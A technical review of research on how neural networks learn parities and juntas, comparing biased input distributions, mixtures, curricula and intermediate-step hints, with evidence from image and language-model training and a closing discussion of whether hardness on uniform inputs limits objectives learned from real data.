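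The proof looks repairable. The learner does find x₂ and x₃, and the label equals x₁ among examples with x₂ = +1 and x₃ = −1, so the learner could repeat the test with the known bits held fixed. The result also has independent support, since Medvedev and colleagues point out that a similar result follows from 2016 work by Bshouty and Costa.

The result for gradient descent on juntas uses the randomised version of the mixture. The trainer draws a mean for each bit uniformly between −1 and 1, then mixes inputs with those means and uniform inputs in equal parts. A 2025 theorem by Cornacchia and colleagues covered error on the biased inputs themselves, and this result extends it to uniform target inputs and noisy labels. The guarantee is weaker than the one for parities, because the error is bounded by a constant times (η + ε^c), where the constant and c depend on k, and this bound does not come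 down to the noise rate. Whether gradient descent can learn all juntas from a single fixed distribution remains open.

The experiments used a parity of k − 2 bits whose sign flips when two other bits are both −1. With k = 9 and d = 50, training on the mixture was again far more efficient than training on uniform inputs. With k = 7, the advantage grew with d.

### The link to membership queries

In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and asks for its label. Queries are adaptive if the learner can use earlier labels to choose the next input, and non-adaptive if it has to fix the whole list in advance. The method that Mossel and colleagues credited to Blum and Langley changes one input into another bit by bit. It works with either kind of query, but an adaptive learner can find the step where the label flips with fewer queries.

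Medvedev and colleagues prove that non-adaptive queries and randomised positive distribution shift make the same classes learnable, if any efficient algorithm is allowed. A learner with query access can draw inputs from the chosen training distribution and request their labels. Conversely, the trainer can make a list of m queries and train on the uniform distribution over it. On the order of m log m random draws, times a factor for the permitted error, are enough to include every query at least once. If the list is made without randomness, the training distribution is deterministic.

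For a parity, this conversion gives a more efficient method than the half-and-half mixture. The list can consist of the d inputs with exactly one −1 bit. Such an input has label −1 exactly when its −1 bit belongs to S. For d = 50, it takes about 225 random draws on average to see all 50 inputs. If some labels are wrong, the learner needs to see each input several times and take a majority vote on its label. This assumes that errors are independent when the same input appears more than once, as they are in Medvedev and colleagues' definition.

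Training a network only on these 50 inputs would do little to make it compute the parity correctly on uniform ones. The equivalence therefore holds when any learner is allowed, but it does not extend to gradient descent. It also shows that randomised training distributions make decision trees of depth about log d learnable, as well as DNF formulas when the target inputs are uniform. Vitaly Feldman and Bshouty had already given non-adaptive query algorithms for these two classes. No one has shown that a network can learn either class by gradient descent from such a distribution. Under cryptographic assumptions, general circuits are hard to learn even with adaptive queries, so neither deterministic nor randomised distributions make them learnable.

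### Whether the order still matters

Medvedev and colleagues argue that the essential factor in the earlier curriculum results is the overall training distribution, not the order of the examples. Their experiment supports this when the trainer can choose the mixture. The result does not contradict the 2023 proof that order can change the number of steps, because that proof covers data with extremely few biased examples.

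Sorting the data can reduce the number of examples needed by a larger factor when the biased share ρ is smaller, since that number grows as 1/ρ on sorted data and as 1/ρ² on shuffled data.

| Biased share ρ | Factor saved by sorting |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |

These factors apply only while the biased examples remain the best source of information about S. With a half-and-half mixture, a separate biased stage can save little, and in the 2023 experiments it increased the number of steps.

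A trainer with a fixed dataset could use the same idea without separate stages. If 1% of the examples are biased, the trainer can pick them out by Hamming weight and draw them often enough to fill half of every batch. This oversampling changes the effective distribution, but it requires the same sorting as a curriculum and repeats a small set of examples many times. Medvedev and colleagues drew fresh examples in all their experiments, so their results don't show how well oversampling would work.

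No general theorem shows that a mixture can replace any curriculum. For parities, the evidence is the experiment with one large parity and the theorem for a modified procedure. Neither compares the mixture with a two-stage curriculum that uses the same total number of biased and uniform examples.

### Removing hints in stages or mixing them together

*Learning through Internalization*, by Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues, compares stages with a mixture more directly, but it uses intermediate results instead of biased inputs. It shares two authors with the paper on positive distribution shift. Internalization here means that a network first learns a calculation with the steps supplied or written out, then learns to give the answer without them.

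In the parity experiment, the input has 25 uniform bits, 12 of which form the support. The network also receives 11 hints. The first hint is the first support bit, the second is the product of the first two, and so on up to the product of the first 11. When all the hints are available, the label is the last hint times the remaining support bit, so the network only has to find a product of two inputs. The trainer flips 10% of the labels at random.

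The curriculum removes the hints one at a time, starting with the last. Without the 11th hint, the label is the 10th hint times two support bits. By the final stage, the network has only the original 25 bits. In the reported runs, random bits replace the removed hints. The mixture contains the same stages, but the trainer draws the stage at random throughout training.

Given the same total computation, a network with one hidden layer failed when trained without hints but succeeded with either the curriculum or the mixture. The test used only the 25 original bits. Ordering the stages was therefore unnecessary in this experiment, although the curriculum's stages were a natural way to construct the mixture.

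A calculation suggests why. In the mixture, the last hint is present in one of the 12 stages, so the average product of the label, that hint and the last support bit is 0.8/12, or 0.067, where 0.8 accounts for the label noise. The 36 inputs form only 630 pairs, so this signal is easy to find. The corresponding average for the 10th hint and the last two support bits is twice as large, because that hint is present in two stages. The averages keep rising up to the product of all 12 support bits, which matches the label in every stage, apart from noise. These terms lead from a pair to the full parity, much like a staircase function.

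The failure without hints reflects the network's limits more than the problem's difficulty. A program could quickly check all 5.2 million possible supports of 12 bits out of 25 against a few hundred noisy examples, although Tsilivis and colleagues remark that any computationally efficient algorithm should fail here.

Because the hints are products of support bits, this mixture is a target-dependent distribution. It also changes the network's input, which the original definition does not allow, so Tsilivis and colleagues generalise the definition to cover it.

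### A Transformer that no longer needs the steps

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified Transformer can learn a parity with written-out steps and then compute it without writing them. The models in Kim and Suzuki's theorem still had to write the steps at test time. In the new proof, bits are 0 or 1, a parity is a sum modulo 2, and step t is the parity of the first t support bits.

The model has one layer. At each position, it multiplies the earlier values by adjustable weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed function that is 0 at even integers, 1 at odd integers, and linear in between. The output is the correct parity if the weights are −1 on the support bits and 0 elsewhere. As in Malach and colleagues' special model, training only has to find S.

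In the first phase, the model sees all the steps and learns to predict each from the ones before. In each later phase, the trainer removes one more step from the beginning, and the model must produce the next remaining step directly from the input bits. At the start of phase t, the model can already compute the parity of the first t − 1 support bits. The new target includes one more support bit, so only one weight has to change.

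Gradient descent can find that weight without a search. As long as the error in the model's weighted sum is less than 1, the squared error is a quadratic function of the weights, so gradient descent behaves as it does in linear regression and moves the weight on the missing bit towards −1. Rounding the weights to whole numbers at the end of the phase removes the remaining error.

Training has k phases, each taking on the order of d steps on a batch of about d³ log d examples. The final model computes the parity correctly on every input. For d = 20, the constants in the proof require a batch of more than a billion examples. In an experiment with 20 bits and degree 9, batches of 1,024 were enough, and the weights did not need rounding.

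The theorem shows how a network can keep a result it could not have learned from the final labels alone. The training data already reveals S, as Kim and Suzuki's steps do, so the theorem does not give a faster way to find S.

### Accuracy on shifted inputs

Learning to skip intermediate steps can reduce accuracy on inputs from other distributions. Tsilivis and colleagues measured this with counters, tasks in which the model adds a sequence of numbers modulo n. A counter modulo 2 computes the parity of all its inputs. They trained Transformers on uniformly drawn sequences, first with every running total written out and then with the totals removed one by one. They counted a run as successful if the final answer was right more than 95% of the time.

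Models that wrote out all the totals succeeded on both uniform and shifted inputs, while models trained only on the final answer failed. Gradually removing the totals often produced models that could answer directly on uniform inputs, but far fewer of those models also succeeded on shifted inputs. In runs with counters modulo 3 and 4 over 25 inputs, accuracy on shifted inputs declined as the trainer removed more totals.

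For the counter modulo 2, each bit in the shifted inputs was 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. A sequence of 25 such bits contains 20 ones on average, but only 0.2% of uniform sequences contain 20 or more. A model that adds all the inputs at once is therefore rarely trained on such totals when its training sequences are uniform. This is the reverse of the failure in which networks trained on biased inputs could not compute parities on uniform ones. A model that writes out each running total is safer because every step adds one number, whatever the final sum.

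Tsilivis and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that one layer has trouble learning to add many numbers reliably from uniform sequences. Their parity theorem avoids the problem because the function that turns a sum into a parity is fixed and correct from the start.

The schedule also affected whether internalization succeeded. For counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, removing the totals from the beginning worked in about a third of runs, while removing them from the end never worked. A mixture avoids having to choose which end to remove totals from. Tsilivis and colleagues trained models on sequences with a randomly chosen number of written totals and added a marker for the length of the requested answer. With as many training examples as the curriculum used, the models could learn both to answer directly and to write out every total.

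Models trained on the fixed mixture were more accurate on shifted inputs when asked to write out the totals, but models trained with the curriculum were not. A curriculum ends with examples that contain no written totals, so a model can lose the more reliable method while it learns the shorter one. The mixture includes examples of both methods until the end of training.

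## Structure and order in real training data

In the parity experiments, a trainer helped the network learn by choosing the bias, mixing the inputs or supplying intermediate steps. Photographs and text usually come without such preparation. How far the parity results apply to them depends on whether they already contain easy signals that lead a network to the harder ones, and on whether the order of the examples makes any further difference.

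Three effects are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The order of the data can help, as when biased inputs come before uniform ones. Easy examples can help even when the data are shuffled, as in the half-and-half mixture. And a network can learn the easy parts of a task first whatever the order of the data, as it does with a staircase function on uniform inputs.

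### Simple statistics first

The simplest way for two classes of images to differ is in the average value of each pixel. They can also differ in their covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and in higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once.

When inputs are uniform, the two classes of a k-bit parity have the same averages, covariances and other statistics of every order below k, because any k − 1 bits are uniform and independent among inputs with a given label. Biasing the inputs makes the parity's bits covary with the label, which is equivalent to their averages differing between the classes.

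Real images have such differences, and networks use them early in training. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that SGD first learns an essentially linear classifier. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which features of the data matter at each stage. They made three synthetic copies of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a ResNet18 image network on each version from the same starting weights and tested it on real photographs.

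| Synthetic training images | What they reproduce in each class | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise fitted to each class | averages and covariances | about 50 |
| Output of ten image generators, one per class | also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
| Output of a large diffusion model | more of the higher-order statistics | about 2,000 |

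For the first 50 steps, a network trained only on fitted noise classified real photographs as well as one trained on real photographs. With batches of 128, those steps cover 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set.

The same order appeared in a two-layer network, other convolutional networks and a vision Transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, so small random starting weights can't be the whole explanation. Refinetti and colleagues did not run the test on ImageNet, which would have required a separate image generator for each of its 1,000 classes.

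They also showed that a model can use more complex statistics without computing a more complex function. A single neuron always separates two classes with a flat boundary, but in their example that boundary first followed the difference between the class averages, then tilted to account for the covariances, and finally shifted again in response to fourth-order statistics.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one test, they edited images of one class so that their averages and covariances matched those of another class, changing the pixels as little as possible. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, a ConvNeXt network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the new class. Chance is 10%, and a network that recognised the original objects would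 assign even fewer images to the new class.

In another test, they generated images with the right low-order statistics that were otherwise as random as possible. During training, accuracy peaked first on images that matched only single-pixel statistics, then later and higher on images that also matched covariances. After each peak, accuracy fell, often to below chance, as the networks came to depend on higher-order structure. Network size made very little difference.

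Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of short sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) in text correspond to averages and covariances in images. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on random text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' loss reached its lowest point on single-token text before it did on pair text, both within the first few hundred training steps, and then rose until about step 1,000. It later fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the statistics from the text they were given. Loss did not rise this way on text that matched three- and four-token frequencies, so the evidence for a fixed learning order is weaker beyond pairs.

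*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that networks trained to remove noise from images start to use higher-order correlations only after about 1,000 training steps. Chang and Bergen, cited in *Position* (2026), located a small part of a language model that forms early in training and predicts from token pairs.

*Position* also suggests another explanation for the whole pattern. Networks may simply learn whatever occurs most often in their data, and frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may happen to be simple. The experiments above do not rule this out. This matters less for the comparison with parities, because under either explanation the data contain an easy signal that the network learns without a curriculum.

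Learning simple features first can also lead a network astray. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a complex feature is worth adopting only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the feature's own description. With few examples, a network may therefore rely on a simple but misleading feature, and switch to the complex one only when it has more data. Networks followed this sequence on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark.

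### Removing the simple statistics

If simple statistics make images easier to learn, removing them should slow learning. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested this on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on a larger set of photographs in ten classes. They first edited the images as little as possible so that every class had the same average image. They measured difficulty by training networks on growing amounts of data and adding up the losses on held-out images.

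This edit slowed learning and raised the final loss in every network and on every dataset. Making the networks wider than about 1,000 neurons did not compensate. The effect was still much milder than for a parity on uniform inputs, because equal averages leave the covariances and higher-order statistics in place.

Removing the differences in covariance as well gave mixed results. Simple feedforward networks usually learned more slowly than with equal averages alone. Two modern architectures did worse at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the editing method, which transforms each class differently and so leaves traces of the label in the higher-order statistics. Their alternative methods avoided this problem, but on some datasets they made learning easier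 by acting like data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. The experiments are therefore good evidence that differences in averages help learning, but they provide little evidence about the effect of covariances.

### How easy structure speeds up harder structure

*Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) analyzes a case in which learning simple statistics first helps a network learn the rest, which is not guaranteed in general. The paper was motivated by the fact that higher-order statistics are hard to learn in theory, yet networks learn them quickly from real images and perform far worse without them.

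In their model, inputs have d dimensions and come in two classes. One class is pure noise, and the other has extra structure along two hidden directions, u and v. Inputs in the second class vary more than noise along u, which shows in the covariances. Along v they cluster around two points, but their variance is adjusted to match the noise, so only fourth-order statistics reveal v. Two hidden numbers, called latent variables, determine where each input lies along u and v.

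If the latent variables are independent, a single neuron trained by SGD needs about d·log² d examples to find u but at least d³ to find v. If they are positively correlated, d·log² d examples are enough for both.

The reason lies in the first phase of training. Let α_u and α_v measure how closely the neuron's weights line up with u and v. Both start at about 1/√d. Leaving out a small correction, α_v then grows at the rate

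c₁₁·α_u + 4c₀₄·α_v³,

where c₁₁ and c₀₄ are constants, and c₁₁ is zero when the latent variables are independent. With d = 128, α_v starts at about 0.09 and its cube at about 0.0007, so without the first term there is almost no push towards v. With it, α_v grows at the same pace as α_u. The effect is similar to that of a staircase function, in which an easy term leads to a harder one.

For d = 128, d³ is 2.1 million and d·log² d is about 3,000. That comparison overstates the gap, because the two results assume different learning rates. At a single rate low enough for both proofs to apply, the comparison is between d³ and roughly d²·log² d, or about 390,000. The positive result also requires α_u and α_v to start with the same sign, which happens half the time. Simulated networks with 512 hidden neurons didn't have this problem. They began to use the higher-order structure after about 10,000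 steps when the latent variables were correlated, compared with a million or more when they were independent.

Correlation also makes v partly visible in the covariances, which might have explained the whole effect. To check, Bardone and Goldt tested the trained networks on Gaussian inputs with the same averages and covariances. The loss on these inputs diverged from the loss on the real task after about 10,000 steps, so by then the networks were using information that the covariances do not contain.

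The link to real images is indirect. On CIFAR-10, the test loss falls smoothly, as it does in the correlated model, without the long plateaus of the independent model. But Bardone and Goldt did not measure latent variables in photographs, and other kinds of structure could also produce a smooth curve.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) identifies structure in images that researchers can measure directly. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In image patches whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases contain the higher-order structure, including edges. In natural images, the amplitudes fall steadily as the waves get finer, following a power law.

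Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. Early in training the swap made no difference, so the network was relying on amplitudes. Later its performance on the swapped patches fell.

They then analysed a model in which two classes have identical amplitudes and differ only in their phases. If all waves are equally strong, a single neuron needs on the order of N³ steps, where N is the number of pixels. For a 16 × 16 patch, that is about 17 million steps, ignoring constants. With a power-law spectrum, the number of steps can grow almost in proportion to N. Experiments with convolutional networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 showed a similar speed-up.

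This is the closest counterpart to biased inputs so far. The spectrum is the same for both classes, so it gives no information about the label, just as a bias shared by all the bits gives no information about which of them belong to S. It makes learning easier by changing what information the labelled examples provide. However, the theorem covers only one neuron and one artificial change to the phases, and images can have other regularities that make learning easier or harder.

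### Ordering images by difficulty

All of these results come from shuffled data. The idea of ordering the data goes back at least to 1993, when Jeffrey Elman argued for "starting small", but most current work follows *Curriculum Learning* (2009), by Yoshua Bengio and three co-authors. They proposed showing a network easier examples first, and reported benefits in simple experiments. In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), mentioned earlier, Luca Saglietti and others analysed a simple model from the 2009 paper. In the example they present, the curriculum made learning faster but improved the final result only modestly.

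The largest test on images found even less benefit from ordering the data. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 models. They scored each image by how often networks that had not trained on it classified it correctly. The training set then grew, starting with the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection. They tried 180 growth schedules for each order on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each.

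Wu and colleagues found that no schedule, in any order, was significantly better than ordinary training when they gave ordinary training the same number of attempts. Many schedules beat the average of ordinary training, but the best of 180 schedules will usually beat an average by luck. The best average on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

Easy-first training improved accuracy when training was very short, at 1,760 and 352 steps, but made no difference at 17,600 steps. Hard-first training did not improve accuracy in the two shorter runs. At 352 steps, a training set that grew in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with fewer images.

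Easy-first training also did much better than the alternatives when 20% to 80% of the labels were wrong. At least part of this benefit came from which images were used, since the best schedules at noise levels of 20% and 60% never used the mislabelled ones. Results on a larger dataset of food photographs followed the same pattern as those on CIFAR.

Wu and colleagues' other main finding, that similar networks learn images in a similar order, may explain the null result. They trained 142 combinations of architecture and training method on shuffled data and recorded when each network learned each image for good. Easy-first training left the order mostly unchanged, and only hard-first training clearly changed it. If a network already learns easy images first, a curriculum that enforces the same order adds little.

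### Larger networks need less help

Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024), in *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, proposed network size as another reason. Their task is equivalent to a two-bit parity with many irrelevant input dimensions. The inputs form four noisy clusters, at opposite ends of two perpendicular axes, and the label depends on which axis the cluster lies on. After a 45-degree rotation, the label is the product of two signs.

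Their experiment separates the effect of showing easy examples first from the effect of including them at all. One network saw easy examples first, with the signal starting at three times its normal strength and falling to normal over the first tenth of training. Another saw the same mix of easy and normal examples in random order. A third saw no easy examples. The ordered examples gave the best results with moderate noise and four hidden neurons, the fewest that can solve the task, so the benefit did not come just from having easy examples.

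The advantage disappeared in sufficiently large networks. A small network fails if none of its neurons starts near one of the clusters, but easy examples early in training can correct a poor start. A large network has enough neurons that some are likely to start in the right place anyway. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues report the same trend on more realistic datasets.

This parity has only two bits, so a larger network is unlikely to replace a curriculum for every task. In the 2023 experiments on mixed inputs, even a very wide network learned a parity of degree 7 faster when it saw biased examples first. Extra neurons raise the chance that at least one starts close to the parity's support, but any random neuron is very unlikely to do so when the support is large.

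### Ordering text

Controlled experiments on language models are rarer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that researchers seldom manipulate training data at realistic scale because of the cost. Small experiments show that the structure of the data matters. In one that the review describes, Chan and colleagues trained Transformers on synthetic sequences, and the models learned to use examples in their input only when items recurred in bursts and the data included many rare classes.

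*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested the effect of order with three curricula, which ordered pretraining text by vocabulary diversity, length or how well the text compresses. For each, the researchers collected the text used up to the model's best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained again. Models trained on the shuffled text did better than models trained on a random sample of the full data, but worse than models trained on the same text in curriculum order. This suggests that both selection and order helped. But the comparison favours the ordered runs, because the researchers had picked curricula whose performance peaked early and then dropped, and had cut the data at the peak.

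*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. According to a statistical model of the training runs, the models went through the same sequence of learning phases in all four cases, but the order changed how long they spent in each phase. In small models, random order gave noisier gradients and less stable late training. These gaps narrowed as the models grew, which is consistent with Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' account. Sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw each source of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source order.

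A fine-tuning comparison, where training continues on a narrower task, gives another partial null result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained language models to write neural network designs. At most steps, random order reached about the same best score as the curriculum. The paper reports one clear win for the curriculum, 0.322 to 0.258, but random order won another step by an equally large margin, 0.387 to 0.322, which the paper counts as no real difference. The stronger finding is that training was more stable with the curriculum. In one epoch with random order, none of the fifteen generated designs worked, which never happened with the curriculum.

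The gains from progressive distillation in BERT also don't show whether the order of training text matters, because the method changes what the student copies and leaves that order unchanged. GPT-3 and T5, the large models that Wu and colleagues cite as standard uses of a curriculum, don't test order either. Their developers mixed sources of text in uneven proportions, which changes how often each source appears.

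### Why uneven proportions can help

The proportions of topics in training data can matter even when their order does not and learning one topic does not help with any other. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced positive distribution shift, illustrates this with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. A student has 100 hours to study, and the error rate on each part is one divided by the hours spent on it.

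| Hours on European / Chinese history | Error from European part | Error from Chinese part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.9/90 = 1.0% | 0.1/10 = 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 75 / 25 | 0.9/75 = 1.2% | 0.1/25 = 0.4% | 1.6% |

It is therefore better to give the neglected topic more than its share of the exam. The first few hours on a topic reduce its error the most, so moving 15 hours to the neglected topic lowers the overall error. In general, if error falls as n^(−α) with the number of examples n, and the topics are equally hard, the best share for a topic is proportional to its share of the test raised to the power 1/(α + 1). When α = 1, this is the square root, which gives a 3 to 1 split here. When α = 1/2, the best split is about 81 to 19, and the error is only 3% lower than when the split matches the exam. With one common topic and 99 rare ones, the best split can save up to about a quarter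 of the examples.

This gain is statistical, because it comes from allocating a limited number of examples to the topics where they reduce error most. No topic becomes easier to learn, and a student with unlimited computing power would benefit too. When errors follow a power law, the best proportions lower the error by a constant factor but do not make it fall faster as the data grow. Medvedev and colleagues note that n could also count training steps, in which case the gain is in time, but it still comes from dividing a fixed total among topics.

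Biased inputs help with parities in a different way, by removing the need to search for S. Medvedev and colleagues mention such computational gains as a separate and possibly stronger benefit of changing the training distribution, but do not analyze them.

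## What hardness under uniform inputs says about objectives learned from real data

Gradient descent provably cannot learn certain functions efficiently from uniform inputs. This does not by itself show that gradient training on real data cannot instil an objective that is one of those functions. An objective here means the function that training rewards the network for computing. Networks learn from photographs and text partly because these contain simple signals, while a parity on uniform inputs contains none.

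*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) gives a reason to take the argument seriously. It treats parity learning as a model of any concept that depends on several attributes together, where no smaller subset of them carries information about the label. The examples look like random noise until the learner has found all of these attributes.

*The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more general argument that gradient training can learn an algorithm only if the algorithm consists of simpler pieces that are each easy to find and each reduce the loss. The post concludes that if training large language models involves problems like parity, the models probably learn through easier material and end up with methods that work but are not the best possible. But it denies that the parity barrier limits what these models can do in mathematics.

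The author concedes that language models may never need to solve such problems, and agreed with a commenter who called how often they arise a crux. The author replied that much of human thinking seems highly parallel, but that the brain may also run long sequential processes that give no partial results, which a model that imitates people would also have to reproduce.

### What the argument takes for granted

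To get from the theorems to real training, the argument needs several assumptions.

| | What the lower bounds assume | What may differ in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | independent, balanced bits | unbalanced or dependent features |
| Order | one distribution throughout | a mix that changes during training |
| Labels | only the final answer | worked steps, explanations, partial credit |
| Compute | too little to search for the support | enough, if the degree is small |
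| Target and network | a random member of a large class, or a network that treats all positions alike | one fixed objective, often learned by a pretrained network |

The barrier assumes that a model learns the parity by gradient descent on labelled examples. A language model may have read mathematical texts that explain Gaussian elimination, and could then work out a hidden parity from examples in its input without having learned that parity in training. The LessWrong post gives this as a reason why the barrier does not carry over.

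Learning a parity of five bits out of 100 takes about a hundred million uniform examples, ignoring constants. That is a lot of compute for such a small rule, but not impossible. With ten bits, the same estimate is 10¹⁸ examples.

The last row of the table matters because an objective is a single function, while most of the bounds concern a class. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026), a physics paper, shows what is needed to get from a bound on a class to a result about one member. It argues that a network cannot efficiently learn to model strings of n bits whose product is +1 more often than under a uniform distribution. In its example, the product is always +1. The proof adds n random bits to each string, which makes the original distribution one member of a large family. The statistical-query bound applies to the family. To apply it to the one member, the paper assumes that every member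 is equally hard for a randomly initialised network, because reshuffling the bits turns one member into another.

This assumption is reasonable for random starting weights and interchangeable bits, but much less so for a pretrained network, which already responds to some features more than others. Shoshani and Shamir avoid the assumption for parities of high degree, but their proof requires a weight distribution with no preferred direction, which also excludes a pretrained network.

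### A rule with five conditions

Suppose an office records whether each of 100 conditions holds for a case, and approves the case when an even number (possibly zero) of five particular conditions fail. The learner does not know which five matter. If +1 stands for a condition that holds or an approval, and −1 for a condition that fails or a rejection, the decision is a parity of degree 5.

When each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, the approval rate is 50% whether or not a given condition holds. The same is true for any combination of up to four conditions, so a learner that looks for a partial pattern will find none.

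When each condition holds 90% of the time, the office approves 70% of the cases where a given condition holds and 30% of those where it fails. The covariance between each condition and the decision is 0.8⁴ − 0.8⁶, or about 0.147. An irrelevant fact has zero covariance with the decision, so a modest number of cases is enough to identify the five conditions.

But the cases that test the full rule are now rare. Three or more conditions fail in only 0.86% of cases, compared with half when the conditions are balanced. The table shows how the two effects trade off.

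| Each condition holds | Covariance with approval | Rough number of cases to detect it | Cases with three or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | no number is enough | 50% |
| 60% | 0.0015 | 420,000 | 32% |
| 75% | 0.047 | 460 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.147 | 46 | 0.9% |
| 98% | 0.067 | 230 | 0.008% |

At 75%, a few hundred cases are enough to make the signal visible, and one case in ten has at least three failures, so a model could learn the whole rule from ordinary data.

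Longer rules have no such middle ground if all their conditions hold equally often. With 20 conditions, the signal is far too weak when each condition holds 75% of the time. At 95% it is strong enough, but ten or more conditions fail in only about one case in 90 million, whereas on uniform inputs an average of ten fail.

### The case against the argument

The barrier depends on balanced, independent bits, and a modest change in the data can remove it. In the example, moving from 50% to 60% cuts the rough number of cases from a hundred million to 420,000. Chandrasekaran and Klivans call the lower bound for juntas "extremely brittle" because a slight random change to uniform inputs makes the problem easy for functions of few enough bits.

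Medvedev and colleagues argue that because networks are hard to train in the worst case, their success in practice must depend on avoiding that case. They want theorists to take any function that a network can represent and ask which training distributions make it learnable, rather than ask which functions gradient descent can learn. Under that approach, hardness on uniform inputs is a property of the function and the distribution together, so it doesn't show that the function is hard to learn in general.

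This is enough to refute the argument as stated. What follows for a particular objective is less clear, partly because what counts as "slight" depends on the length of the rule. For a rule with 20 conditions, raising the chance that each condition holds from 50% to 60% still requires collecting about 4 × 10²⁶ cases.

### Whether real data provide the signal

A helpful distribution may exist without being the one a network trains on. The image experiments found simple differences between classes such as cats and trucks, but nobody has shown that an arbitrary objective would have them too. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) gives evidence that neither natural inputs alone nor natural target functions alone guarantee that learning is tractable.

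Smoothed analysis doesn't settle whether hardness under uniform inputs carries over to real data, because it draws the bits' means at random after fixing the target. The means in real data aren't drawn this way, and a few balanced conditions can restore part of the hardness.

Suppose four of the office's conditions hold 90% of the time and the fifth holds exactly half the time. The fifth condition's mean is zero, and the other four covariances are each multiplied by it, so all four are zero. The fifth condition's own covariance is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. A learner can find that condition first and then look only at cases where it holds, in which each of the others has a covariance of 0.18.

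If two conditions are balanced, no single condition covaries with approval. The product of the two balanced conditions does, but the learner has to find that pair among 4,950 pairs of facts. In general, the smallest group of conditions whose product covaries with approval is the set of all the balanced ones. The size of that group is also the leap of the function, which Abbe and colleagues conjecture determines training time. The difficulty of learning a real objective therefore depends more on how many of its conditions are nearly balanced than on how many it has in total.

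Someone preparing a dataset could also remove the signal by accident. If they resample the cases so that no single condition predicts approval, perhaps to stop a network from taking shortcuts, the network loses the information that would have led it to the full rule.

Dependence between conditions can help or hurt. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, consider inputs whose bits always agree. If the number of bits is even, the target is always +1, which is trivial to learn. If it is odd, the target equals each bit, as in Daniely and Malach's construction. So whether conditions that tend to fail together reveal a rule can depend on whether the rule has an even or odd number of them.

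A trainer may need to know the target function to supply a better input distribution. For parities this isn't necessary, because biased inputs work whichever bits the parity depends on. For circuits in general, the only known method that always works encodes a description of the target in the inputs, so a developer who doesn't already have the function can't use it. Needing to know the target is less of an obstacle when people write the training material, because a textbook author knows the method being taught and picks examples to show it.

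### Learning a different function

Even when biased data lead a network to the right conditions, it may learn a rule that differs from the intended one on rare inputs. The following simpler rules all do well when each of the office's conditions holds 90% of the time.

| Rule | Errors when conditions hold 90% of the time | Errors when they hold 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if no condition fails | 7.3% | 46.9% |
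| Approve unless exactly one fails | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| Approve if none or two fail | 0.05% | 15.6% |

In 10,000 cases, about 81 would have three failures and four or five would have four. The chance that any of the 10,000 would have all five is about one in ten. If a small share of the decisions contain clerical errors, the data barely distinguish the last rule from the true one.

Lavie and Ringel make the same point with a predictor that always outputs +1. It is perfect on bits that always agree, but comparing it with parity on uniform inputs shows that it has not learned parity. They use uniform inputs to measure what a model has learned, whatever data it trained on.

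Judged that way, some methods fail on every training set. Lavie and Ringel prove a lower bound on the number of examples that kernel regression, which combines fixed features, needs to reproduce a given component of the target. The training inputs affect the bound only through the average squared size of that component and of the target. For a parity of all d bits, both averages are the same on every set of ±1 inputs, so no choice of training inputs can weaken the bound, which grows exponentially with d. The bound does not apply to networks whose features change during training, and the half-biased, half-uniform mixture shows that such networks can do better.

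The data here barely distinguish a rule from its near copies. This obstacle differs from the parity barrier on uniform inputs, where the data determine the answer but it is hard to compute. More cases would help with five conditions, because there are only 32 combinations to cover. With 20 conditions there are more than a million, and most would never appear.

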